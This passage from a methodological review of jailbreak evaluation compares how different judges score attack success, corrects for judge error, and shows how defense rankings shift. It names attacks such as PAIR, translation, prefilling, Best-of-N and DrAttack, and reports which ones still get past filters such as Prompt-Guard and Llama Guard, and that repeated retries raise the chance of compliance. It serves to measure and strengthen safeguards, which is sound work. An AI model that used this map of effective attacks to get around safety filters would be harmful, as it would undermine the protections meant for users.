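| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
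| Rephrasing | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| **Mean** | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the strongest attack according to two judges and the weakest according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses that a scoring model had picked for the classifier on Vicuna. They found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone.

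The other disagreements are harder to settle. The classifier scores translation far higher than the Qwen3 judge does and DeepInception far lower, so it is not simply stricter. Nobody labeled the responses independently, so the table cannot show which judge is right about DeepInception. The Qwen3 judge may also be biased, because the same model wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranks first in that judge's column, and guided PAIR's search.

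The three models, however, keep the same order under every judge:

| Model | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2 | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

These are plain means over the eight attacks. The same model has the lowest mean under every judge, but the size of the differences is much less stable. Llama 2's mean is 29 points lower than Qwen3-8B's under one judge and three points lower under another. The strongest-attack ASR is also less stable than the mean. Under the classifier, it is slightly lower for Qwen3-8B (58%) than for Llama 2 (60%), although the difference is a single goal.

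### Two Claude models that change places

An older experiment shows that changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of models. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) tested Anthropic's models with an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's reply. One judge was GPT-4, and an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 scored the response 10 out of 10. The other was a list of refusal phrases. The results below are for the simplest version of the attack, on 50 goals.

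| Judge and number of tries | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 64% | 30% |
| Refusal phrases, one try | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-4, ten tries | 98% | 68% |
| Refusal phrases, ten tries | 32% | 86% |

Claude 2.0 is much safer than Claude 3 Haiku when GPT-4 judges the responses, but much less safe when the phrase list is used, and more tries do not resolve the disagreement. When the responses were inspected by hand, large numbers of false positives appeared only for a third model, Claude 2.1, so GPT-4's ranking is probably the better one here. Claude 2.1 often returned outlines with numbered steps but no content, which both judges counted as successful attacks.

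The choice of judge made little difference when the attack was strong enough. With a fuller version of the prompt, attack success rates were at least 90% for both models under both judges. The strongest attacks on ten other models succeeded 86% to 100% of the time under all four judges that Andriushchenko and colleagues compared.

### An audit that found near-chance accuracy

Comparing judges shows that they disagree, but human labels are needed to measure how often each is wrong. In March 2026, Schwinn and colleagues published a large audit using such labels. They ran five attacks, including plain requests, for 100 HarmBench goals on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A trained version of StrongReject scored the responses. People then rated the responses it flagged from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers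 rated 2,370 responses themselves and hired labelers for another 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the responses to plain requests from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing the score cutoff would not have made the judges reliable. One of them, JailJudge, had between a 48% and 64% chance of scoring a random harmful response above a random harmless one, depending on the attack used on Llama-3.1-8B.

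The judge's errors also changed which attack looked best. On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction. Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful, and Best-of-N fell to last place. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per goal, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

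This is good evidence that a flagged response from Best-of-N often contains nothing harmful, but the near-chance accuracy applies only to responses that StrongReject had already flagged. People labeled no others, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. On a balanced sample of flagged responses, StrongReject itself would score exactly 50% however good it was overall, because it had called all of them harmful. Any judge that resembles it will tend to score near 50% too. The labels also don't cover harmful responses that StrongReject missed, so the correction can only lower a success rate.

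The published counts are inconsistent too. Schwinn and colleagues give the total as 6,642 in one place and 6,442 in another, though the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. They list 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but reverse the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. They also give the judges' average accuracy as both 57% and 53%.

If the counts are right and the percentages were swapped, only about a fifth of the flagged responses were harmful. Even a fairly accurate judge can produce that result when harmful responses are rare. Suppose that one response in 300 is harmful, and that the judge catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Only about 21% of the responses it flags would then be harmful.

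Using several judges may not help. For some goals in the audit, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing on the 41 goals that judges handle best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. That makes the measurement more reliable, but it may miss weaknesses on hard-to-judge requests, such as subtle propaganda.

### Judges that do better, and judges that miss most successes

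In September 2026, Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses and found much higher accuracy. On the first set, of 400 responses that included refusals, the best judge was JADES, with an accuracy of 92.3% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongReject reached 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On the second set, of 330 responses with no refusals, JADES reached 95.2%. The team that built JADES also built the first set, which might have favored JADES, but another team built the second.

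Accuracy overstates how good a judge is on the second set, because people labeled only 73 of the 330 responses successful, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, with a precision of 64.7%. Based on Mu's figures, it found about 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged about 30 other responses. Its success rate would be 26%, close to the human rate of 22%, only because its false positives partly offset the successes it missed. A judge can therefore match the human rate on one attack and be far from it on another.

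*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three small prompted models on 596 responses, using the majority vote of three people as the reference. The last three columns below follow from the published precision and true positive rates.

| Judge | Precision | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 16.0% | 53% | 44% |
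| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 12.6% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3% | 3% |
| **Human labels** | | | | 45% | |

The same responses have a success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. The two Qwen models rarely flag a response wrongly but miss most of the harmful ones, so a researcher who checked only their precision would think them trustworthy. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, and better ones might have raised these low rates. The classifier also had an advantage because the responses came from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate it.

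### When the error rates are published

FAR.AI and MLCommons both published error rates for the judges behind their results, so readers can see how those errors affect the results. Timm and colleagues use three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and count an attack as successful only if the response passes all three. They compared the judge's verdicts with human labels for 600 responses, a fifth of which two people labeled independently. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. These figures may slightly understate the judge's errors, because the team rechecked only the cases where the judge and the human label disagreed.

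The judge missed 24.7% of harmful responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% from Grok 4.3, the two models that the team jailbroke most often, so its misses should not distort the comparison between them much. The miss rate varied more by subject, from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. This matters because Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in a subject. If the judge misses a third of harmful biology responses, a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% on average and would not qualify. Ten jailbreaks did qualify in biology against Grok 4.3, so the judge must have missed fewer of their successes. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none for cyberattacks.

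The MLCommons evaluator errs in the other direction, toward false alarms. Maple and colleagues report that it missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They chose it partly to keep misses low, which tends to raise false alarms. The figures come from 859 human-labeled responses. Nine people labeled the first 40 and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but a single person labeled the rest.

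These error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own responses. An evaluator that flags 37.9% of safe responses would flag 37.9% of all responses even from systems that never misbehave, but MLCommons measured only 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. One likely explanation is that the benchmark contains many plain refusals, which the evaluator recognizes easily, while the human-labeled set contained harder cases.

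MLCommons also grades each system by dividing its rate by that of a reference system, and it expects this to cancel part of the error that all systems share. But false positives can still distort the ratio. Suppose the true rates are 5% for the reference and 20% for the system under test, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% on both. The measured rates are then 14% and 26%. The true ratio of 4 would earn the lowest grade, "Poor", but the measured ratio of 1.9 earns "Fair".

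### Correcting for the judge

Gao recommends reporting the success rate multiplied by the judge's precision, as Schwinn and colleagues did for Best-of-N. The product is the share of all responses that are both flagged and truly harmful, so

measured ASR × precision = TPR × a

This correction removes false positives but leaves out every success the judge missed. In Gao's data, it gives 44% for the HarmBench classifier, close to the true 45%, because that judge misses almost nothing. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gives 8%. Gao notes that the correction cannot fix a low true positive rate.

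Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed, so the precision measured in one study does not apply to another. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, judged a defense that lets through 5% of attacks, it would label 20% of attacks successful. Multiplying that 20% by the old precision of 83.5% gives an estimated success rate of 17%, but the classifier's precision on these responses would be about 24%.

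Multiplying a success rate over goals by precision assumes one flagged response per goal, so this correction needs more care when an attack makes many attempts. If 20% of flagged responses are truly harmful and the errors are independent, a goal with ten flagged responses has an 89% chance of at least one real success. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies the correction goal by goal. For one target with few flagged responses, people labeled them all, and the success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%.

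The alternative is to solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, accounts for missed successes as well as false positives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, using error rates estimated from a human-labeled sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that TPR must exceed FPR, which means the judge does better than guessing.

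*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the two rates are close. In Gao's data, raising the estimated FPR by one percentage point lowers the corrected rate from 45.3% to 44.6% for the HarmBench classifier, but from 45% to 33% for Qwen2.5-3B. With the MLCommons figures, the formula gives a true rate under attack of −42%, a clear sign that the error rates came from a different mix of responses.

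The correction also has to use each system's own error rates. In the example of two equally safe systems, this gives the correct 50% for both. Using the average of the two systems' error rates instead (a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%) gives 38% and 62%. The false gap between the systems is then 23 points, compared with 14 without any correction.

The same applies to attacks, since a judge may handle role-play well and translated text badly. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack where errors might differ. With eight attacks and three models, labeling 100 responses per combination would take 2,400 labels. If an attack succeeds only 2% of the time, a random sample of 100 responses will contain about two real successes, too few to estimate the judge's true positive rate. Researchers can look for more successes among the responses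 the judge flagged, but they must also label some unflagged ones and weight the results to match the full set.

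## How much results vary between runs

Repeating a jailbreak evaluation will probably produce a somewhat different success rate. Five things can cause the difference, and each kind of repeat tests something different.

| What varies | How to repeat it | What the repeats show |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Draw new requests of the same kind | How far the rate depends on which requests were in the test set |
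| Attack's seed | Run the attack's search from a new random start | How reliably the attack finds a working prompt |
| Target's sampling | Send the same prompt again | How often the model changes its answer |
| Judge's sampling | Judge the same response again | How often the judge changes its verdict |
| Choice of attacks | Test other attacks | Whether the model has weaknesses that the first set missed |

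Rerunning an attack's search also produces new responses and new verdicts, so the differences between reruns come from the target and the judge as well as the search.

Judging the same responses again measures how much a judge's verdicts vary, but not whether they are right, because a biased judge may give the same wrong verdict every time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%.

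### The margin of error from the goals

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 50 goals. If the goals are a random sample from a larger population of harmful requests, the measured rate of 20% will differ from the population's rate by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of that difference, as

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 5.7 percentage points

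A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate, here from 9% to 31%. This formula is only approximate for small samples. An exact method gives 10% to 34%, so the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere in that range.

Beyer and colleagues give the confidence interval for 75 successes in 150 as 41.7% to 58.3%, and some papers use as few as 40 or 50 goals. They also calculate that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive if the team had used only public test sets. But they concede that a small set is enough when the effect is large. The exact interval is 93% to 100% for an attack that succeeds on all 50 goals, and 0% to 7% for one that fails on all 50. A defense with a perfect score on 50 goals could therefore still fail on about one goal in 14.

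All these intervals estimate how often the same attack would succeed on other goals of the same kind. Testing enough goals would make the intervals very narrow, but the evaluator would still not know how often an untested attack would succeed.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Jailbreak Foundry* how much results can depend on which attacks are tested. They used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from the papers that introduced them, then ran them on ten models. Against gpt-oss-120b, half of the attacks never succeeded and the mean attack success rate was 9.1%, but one attack reached 82% and another 51%. An evaluator who picked five of the 30 at random would have missed both of these about 69% of the time, and a confidence interval computed over goals would not have shown that such strong attacks existed.

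A confidence interval could also account for the choice of attacks, but only if the attacks were drawn at random from those that attackers will use. Evaluators instead choose from attacks that researchers have published, and attackers can invent new ones after the evaluation ends.

### Eleven attacks on the same 200 goals

The 11-attack comparison by He and colleagues produced 2,200 results for each model. Using n = 2,200 in the standard error formula would make the mean look far too precise, because when one attack fails on a goal, others tend to fail on it too.

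Let m be the number of attacks, n the number of goals and ρ the within-goal correlation, which is 0 if results on the same goal are no more alike than results on different goals and 1 if they are always the same. The evaluation is then worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.3, that is 2,200 / 4 = 550. If the mean ASR is 30%, the margin of error grows from 1.9 points to 3.8. Adding attacks helps less and less, since even an unlimited number on these 200 goals would be worth only 200 / 0.3, or about 667 trials.

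The correlation can be higher than 0.3. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked the open model Vicuna behind seven different safeguards, using the same 100 goals and adapting the attack to each safeguard. One safeguard blocked nearly everything. Across pairs of the other six, the average correlation between results was 0.585. At that level, 2,200 results would be equivalent to about 320 independent ones. Results from eleven different attacks would probably be less correlated, because Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same search method throughout.

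Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. Researchers can also estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole goals, each with all its attacks and attempts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions together with their paraphrases, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The near-duplicate requests in AdvBench also form clusters, so counting each one as a separate goal makes the confidence interval too narrow.

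### Comparing two defenses goal by goal

Using the same goals throughout complicates averaging across attacks but helps when comparing defenses. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 200 goals against defense A and on 48 against defense B. If the evaluator treats these as two separate samples, the 6-point difference has a confidence interval of −3 to +15 points, so B may be no better than A.

But both defenses faced the same goals. Say the attack beats both on 44 goals, only A on 16 and only B on 4. The 44 shared failures and the 136 shared successes of the defenses do not favor either one, so the comparison depends on the other 20 goals. With b = 16 and c = 4,

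standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 2.2 percentage points

The interval is now 2 to 10 points, and B is clearly better on goals like these. Pairing removes the variation that comes from drawing easy or hard goals, because it affects both defenses alike. Pairing requires the result for each goal, as the any-attack ASR does.

One safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's data makes several slightly altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote on the responses. It lowered the success rate from 74% to 65%, and the two intervals, 69–79% and 59–70%, overlap slightly. When the researchers paired the attempts, 43 had succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it. If the safeguard made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about three times in 10,000. That probability is probably too low, because the test treats all 300 pairs as independent, although they come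 from three runs on each of 100 goals.

### Why the highest rate is usually too high

The attack with the highest measured rate is often one that was lucky as well as strong. Take ten attacks that each truly succeed 20% of the time, and test each on its own sample of 50 goals. The expected value of the highest rate is roughly

20% + 1.54 × 5.7% ≈ 29%

where 1.54 is the average value of the largest of ten random draws from a standard normal distribution. The strongest-attack ASR is therefore about nine points too high, although every single rate is an unbiased estimate. With 200 goals per attack the expected maximum falls to about 24%. Using the same 50 goals for every attack also helps, because the attacks then share some of their luck. With a within-goal correlation of 0.3, the expected maximum is about 27%.

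The any-attack ASR does not have this bias, because it never singles out one attack for its results.

The same problem arises when researchers choose the best of many settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested 36 configurations of their coded attack on 100 goals. The mean success rate was 15.9% and the best was 81%. If all 36 had been equally good, chance would have raised the best to about 24%, so most of the gap between the mean and the best reflects real differences between configurations. But the second-best configuration reached 80%, and a difference of one goal is too small to show which of the two is better.

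The usual remedy is to choose the strongest attack on one half of the goals and measure its success rate on the other half. Luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the expected result for the ten equal attacks is the correct 20%. The evaluator can swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results so that every goal contributes to the measurement.

Splitting the goals can understate the strongest attack's success rate when some attacks are stronger than others. Suppose one attack truly succeeds 30% of the time and the other nine 20%. With only 25 goals to choose on, the evaluator would pick the strongest attack about two times in five, and the procedure would report 24% on average. The plain maximum over all 50 goals would average about 32%, which is closer to the true 30%. Its error is also safer for a robustness claim, because it makes the defense look weaker than it is.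 With several hundred goals, the evaluator can choose the strongest attack reliably, and splitting loses most of this disadvantage.

### Small and large differences in published results

Repeated runs sometimes give almost identical results. *LatentBreak* (2025), which introduces an attack, reports success rates for six conditions on 13 models, each over three seeds and 159 goals. The standard deviation is zero in 66 of the 78 cases. In the other 12 it is 0.296 points, the result of one response changing its label in one of the three runs. The paper treats this as evidence that its judge is consistent. The seeds probably repeated only the judging, because new attack searches would be unlikely to produce exactly the same total so often.

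Querying a model on someone else's servers adds a little more variation, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts at 1% to 3% at most for JailbreakBench results. The choice of goals can matter much more. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 58% of the goals that were new to JailbreakBench and 83% of those taken from AdvBench, although gradient search did about equally well on both.

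Alotaibi and Ahmed did repeat the attack's search, running it three times against Vicuna without any safeguard. The average correlation between two runs' results was 0.62. At a success rate of 74%, that means about 15 of the 100 goals changed between success and failure from one run to the next. The judge accounted for little of this variation. When it labeled one run's responses twice, the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.93.

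These figures make it possible to compare the value of more runs with that of more goals. Miller splits the variance of a measured rate into a part that comes from the goals and a part that comes from the runs. With K runs on each of n goals,

variance of the mean rate = (V_goals + V_runs / K) / n

Here the total variance for one run is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. The correlation between runs is the share of that variance that comes from the goals, so V_goals is about 0.119 and V_runs is about 0.073.

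| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 goals, one run each | 4.4 points |
| 100 goals, three runs each | 3.8 points |
| 100 goals, unlimited runs | 3.5 points |
| 300 goals, one run each | 2.5 points |

If an evaluator has 300 runs available, it is better to use them for testing new goals than for repeating the same ones, but repeating a goal is the only way to measure how reliably an attack works on it.

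An attack's reliability between runs is easy to confuse with differences between goals. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier surveys, benchmarks and frameworks judged attacks by success rate alone, and proposed also measuring "attack stability". They run an attack repeatedly on each goal and take the standard deviation of the goals' success rates. This gives the worst possible score, 0.5, to an attack that always succeeds on half the goals and never on the rest, even though every run gives the same result. An attack with a 50% chance on every goal scores close to 0, which counts as very stable, although it succeeds on different goals each time.

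Differences in software can affect results more than the other sources of variation. Beyer and colleagues ran one gradient-search attack on Llama-3.1-8B with small changes to the prompt format, the filter on allowed characters and the numerical precision. Five reasonable versions had success rates from 71% to 85%. Rerunning only one version with new seeds would not have shown how much the versions differed.

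The 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt are a wider test of reproducibility. Their success rates were on average only 0.26 points above the published ones, but individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points and averaged 5.7 points, ignoring the sign. Chance could explain an average gap of that size in small tests. If an attack's true success rate were 84%, the average of the published rates, two independent tests on 50 goals each would differ by about six points on average.

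The procedure also partly explains the near-zero average gap. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, the agents got another try at it, but attacks that did too well got no such check. Without these second tries, the average would have been about two points lower.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five of the attacks with and without the original code. The mean success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with a published mean of 77.0%. They chose some of the five because the rebuilt versions had beaten the published rates by the most, so the typical effect of having the code may be smaller. Even so, a researcher who works only from a paper's text may test a much weaker attack than the paper describes, and so overrate a defense.

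### Changed answers as noise and as a weakness

A model's answers to the same request vary too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label over the 20 responses. Changing only the seed changed the label for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

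This variation persists even at temperature 0, which should remove it. One of the models, Qwen 2.5, gave five identical responses to only 18% of the requests, probably because of rounding differences in the graphics processors. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of responses changed when they reran the same prompts in different batches. The judge also causes some of the label changes. In nine of 154 cases where Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses, Larsen's judge labeled them inconsistently.

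When the measure is the success rate of a single attempt, these changes are noise and largely cancel out. Even if 24% of the 876 requests were coin flips, the overall rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points between seeds. With 50 requests, it would be 3.4 points. Larsen warns that evaluators using different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a real risk for small test sets and close comparisons, but not for a large difference measured on hundreds of requests.

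An attacker who can retry a request needs the model to comply only once, so variation between runs works in the attacker's favor. Nguyen and colleagues, who got Llama 2 to answer half of their plain requests by repeating them, describe its safety training as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". ASR@K measures this risk, unlike the average over seeds, because it counts a request as successful if any of K attempts gets an answer.

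Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two tries to get full compliance, counting only the 454 combinations of request and model that produced it at least once in 20 responses. The other 87% of combinations never did. Many of the requests with unstable labels were also borderline. Labels were unstable for 89% of the requests about copyrighted text and for none of the 15 about self-harm.

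Setting the temperature to 0 hides weaknesses without making the measurement more precise. Miller's example uses true-or-false questions, but it also applies to refusals if they behave the same way. Suppose a model's chance of complying is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the goals. At temperature 1, differences between goals contribute 1/12 to the variance and random sampling contributes 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0% or 100%, sampling contributes nothing, and differences between goals contribute 1/4. The total for one run is 1/4 at either temperature, but the evaluator can reduce it by repeating runs only at temperature 1. Temperature 0 also turns a 30% chance of compliance into a consistent refusal, although an attacker using the deployed model at its normal temperature would have an 83% chance of success within five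 tries. Beyer and colleagues report that most robustness studies nevertheless use temperature 0.

A study that runs five seeds at the deployed temperature can estimate the one-attempt rate from the mean over the seeds and calculate ASR@5 from the same responses.

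## Published defenses whose standing changes

Papers that compare defenses usually rank them by one average. If they also publish a success rate for each attack, readers can rank the defenses by the plain mean, by a mean that gives each family of attacks equal weight, or by the success rate of the strongest attack. In the papers below, weighting families equally changes the order only where two defenses were nearly tied. Ranking by the strongest attack changes the order more often, and sometimes moves a defense several places.

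### Two defenses from 2024

Mazeika and colleagues released a defended model, R2D2, together with HarmBench. They made it by training Zephyr 7B, a small open model, against automated attacks, and offered it as evidence that such training need not make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Comparing R2D2 with the standard Zephyr 7B doesn't isolate the effect of the defense, because the standard version also went through a later stage of training that R2D2 skipped.

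One of their tables gives the results of 15 attacks on a small subset of the goals. Most of the nonzero rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests the subset has about 20 goals. Seven of the attacks use gradients, seven write or evolve whole prompts without gradients, and one is a set of human-written templates. These are the three families used in the means below.

| Model | Mean of 15 attacks | Mean of three families | Strongest attack | Plain requests |
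|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 0.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.7% | 1.2% | 5% | 0% |
| R2D2 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 2.7% | 10% | 0% |

R2D2 and Llama 2 70B swap places when each attack family counts equally. This happens because the weight of the human-written templates rises from a fifteenth to a third, and those templates succeeded 5% of the time against R2D2 and 1% against Llama 2 70B. The four-point gap is less than one goal out of 20, so neither order is good evidence that one model is safer. The last column is more informative about R2D2 because it shows that no attack succeeded more often against it than asking directly.

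*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced another training method, which alters a model's internal representations so that harmful responses break off. Its developers chose their settings using static attacks (prompts fixed in advance) from HarmBench's validation set. They measured attack success with HarmBench's classifier and checked its labels by hand. They also tried several harder attacks, including one that manipulates internal representations directly. Still, a defense tuned on one collection of attacks has an advantage on similar ones. A later re-test, described at the end of this section, gave a very different result.

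### Eight defenses against 16 attacks

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods whose requests and numbers of tries Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. Chu and colleagues also used 16 of the methods to test eight defenses that work from outside the model:

- Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, looks for prompts that resemble jailbreaks.
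- Three generations of Llama Guard, also from Meta, look for harmful content, as does OpenAI's moderation filter.
- A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable.
- Erase deletes parts of the prompt and checks what is left.
- Self-Reminder adds an instruction to behave safely.

They concluded that no defense stopped every attack. They singled out Prompt-Guard as effective against human-written templates and against attacks that start from one.

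The version of their results used here averages most attacks over nine models, the newest being DeepSeek-V3, but averages four attacks over only five open models. The six families are the authors' own, and five of them appear in the defense tests.

| Defense | Mean of 16 attacks | Mean of five families | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 6.6% | 5.5% | 36% |
| Prompt-Guard | 20.4% | 17.8% | 59% |
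| Erase | 20.6% | 18.4% | 58% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22.1% | 21.6% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 31.8% | 31.0% | 59% |
| Llama Guard | 33.8% | 32.6% | 59% |
| Self-Reminder | 44.9% | 45.1% | 79% |
| Perplexity filter | 46.7% | 47.9% | 87% |
| Moderation filter | 50.4% | 50.7% | 87% |
| No defense | 51.3% | 51.6% | 87% |

The order is the same whether attacks or families count equally. By the strongest attack, however, Llama Guard 3 rises from third among the single defenses to first, with a lead of 17 points. Prompt-Guard, which has the lowest mean, is no better by this measure than the two older versions of Llama Guard. (Prompt-Guard and Erase also change places, but the published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so those two are tied either way.)

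Prompt-Guard and Llama Guard 3 each outperform the other on eight of the 16 attacks. Seven of the 16 are templates or start from one, and each of these succeeds at most 1% of the time against Prompt-Guard. The other nine succeed 36% of the time on average against Prompt-Guard and 23% against Llama Guard 3. Prompt-Guard's lower mean therefore depends on how many template-based attacks the researchers included. These make up 44% of the attacks, and Llama Guard 3 would have the lower mean if their share fell below about 39%, which would happen if two typical ones were dropped.

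With all eight defenses running, the mean attack success rate falls to 6.6%, but an obfuscation attack called DrAttack still succeeds 36% of the time. Chu and colleagues noted this and named three other attacks that remained effective.

These levels probably overstate real harm. Plain requests succeeded 42% of the time with no defense, partly because some of the 160 requests are harmless. A filter also gets credit here for blocking harmless requests, which would be a mistake in ordinary use.

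Chu and colleagues also report the bypass rate, which is the share of jailbreak prompts that get past a defense. Because it measures the filter alone, a filter can look much worse by this rate than by the success rate, which also depends on how well the model resists the prompts. In the version of the study with eight models, every prompt from an attack that combines several obfuscations got past the original Llama Guard, but only 22% produced a harmful answer because the models themselves resisted the rest.

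They also ran some of the attacks every two weeks on two OpenAI models. After OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version in February 2024, most human-written templates and obfuscations stopped working well. PAIR's success rate did not decline, and two other automated attacks stayed fairly stable. An average over all these attacks would have shown a large improvement in safety, but the update would have made little difference to someone already using PAIR.

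### Nine defenses on 49 models

*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, with 19 attacks, nine defenses and 49 models on JailbreakBench's 100 goals. An attack counted as successful only if the judge, GPT-4o, gave the response the highest score on a ten-point scale. Adding a defense typically lowered a model's overall success rate by a third to a half. No defense was best on all three of safety, token use and the quality of ordinary answers. Some lowered answer quality by up to 25%, and one family of methods used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model.

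The paper shows the result for each pair of attack and defense as a color on a heat map, with the underlying data in an online repository. The printed averages only loosely limit how often the strongest attack could have succeeded. For example, the overall success rate of attacks on GPT-4o without any added defense was below 3%. If the 19 attacks count equally, one of them could have succeeded on nearly 57% of the goals.

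Luo and Han later tested GPT-4o on the same 100 goals, also with 19 attacks. Their plain mean is 30.7%, and their strongest attack succeeded on 98% of the goals. The two studies share only a few attacks, and Luo and Han also allowed 5 to 80 attempts per goal and used HarmBench's more lenient classifier, so several differences could have contributed to the gap between the studies' results. But a defense tested on this model would have had almost nothing left to block under the first study's conditions and a great deal under Luo and Han's.

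The choice of attacks in PandaGuard also favors defenses that recognize old templates. Five of the 19 attacks are role-play templates from one website, which gives them 26% of the weight in a plain mean. At least one was still fairly effective, with an average success rate of 15% across the models, second only to an automated random search at 24%.

Replacing the judge changed the measured attack success rates for every defense. A list of refusal phrases consistently gave higher rates than three language-model judges and agreed with them barely more often than chance would predict (0.07 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Shen and colleagues therefore recommend checking results with more than one judge.

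### The recommended combinations in CASCADE

CASCADE, the 2026 study by Luo and Han, is the most useful of these comparisons to recalculate, because its appendix gives the success rate of every attack against every configuration tested. Luo and Han selected a total of five attacks from groups of similar ones, keeping those that worked well on undefended models. They then ranked combinations of 15 defenses by the average of the percentage reductions in attack success rate on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They chose these two older models because attacks on them usually succeed without a defense, so a defense has more to reduce. In trial runs on the most advanced commercial models, success rates were close to zero.

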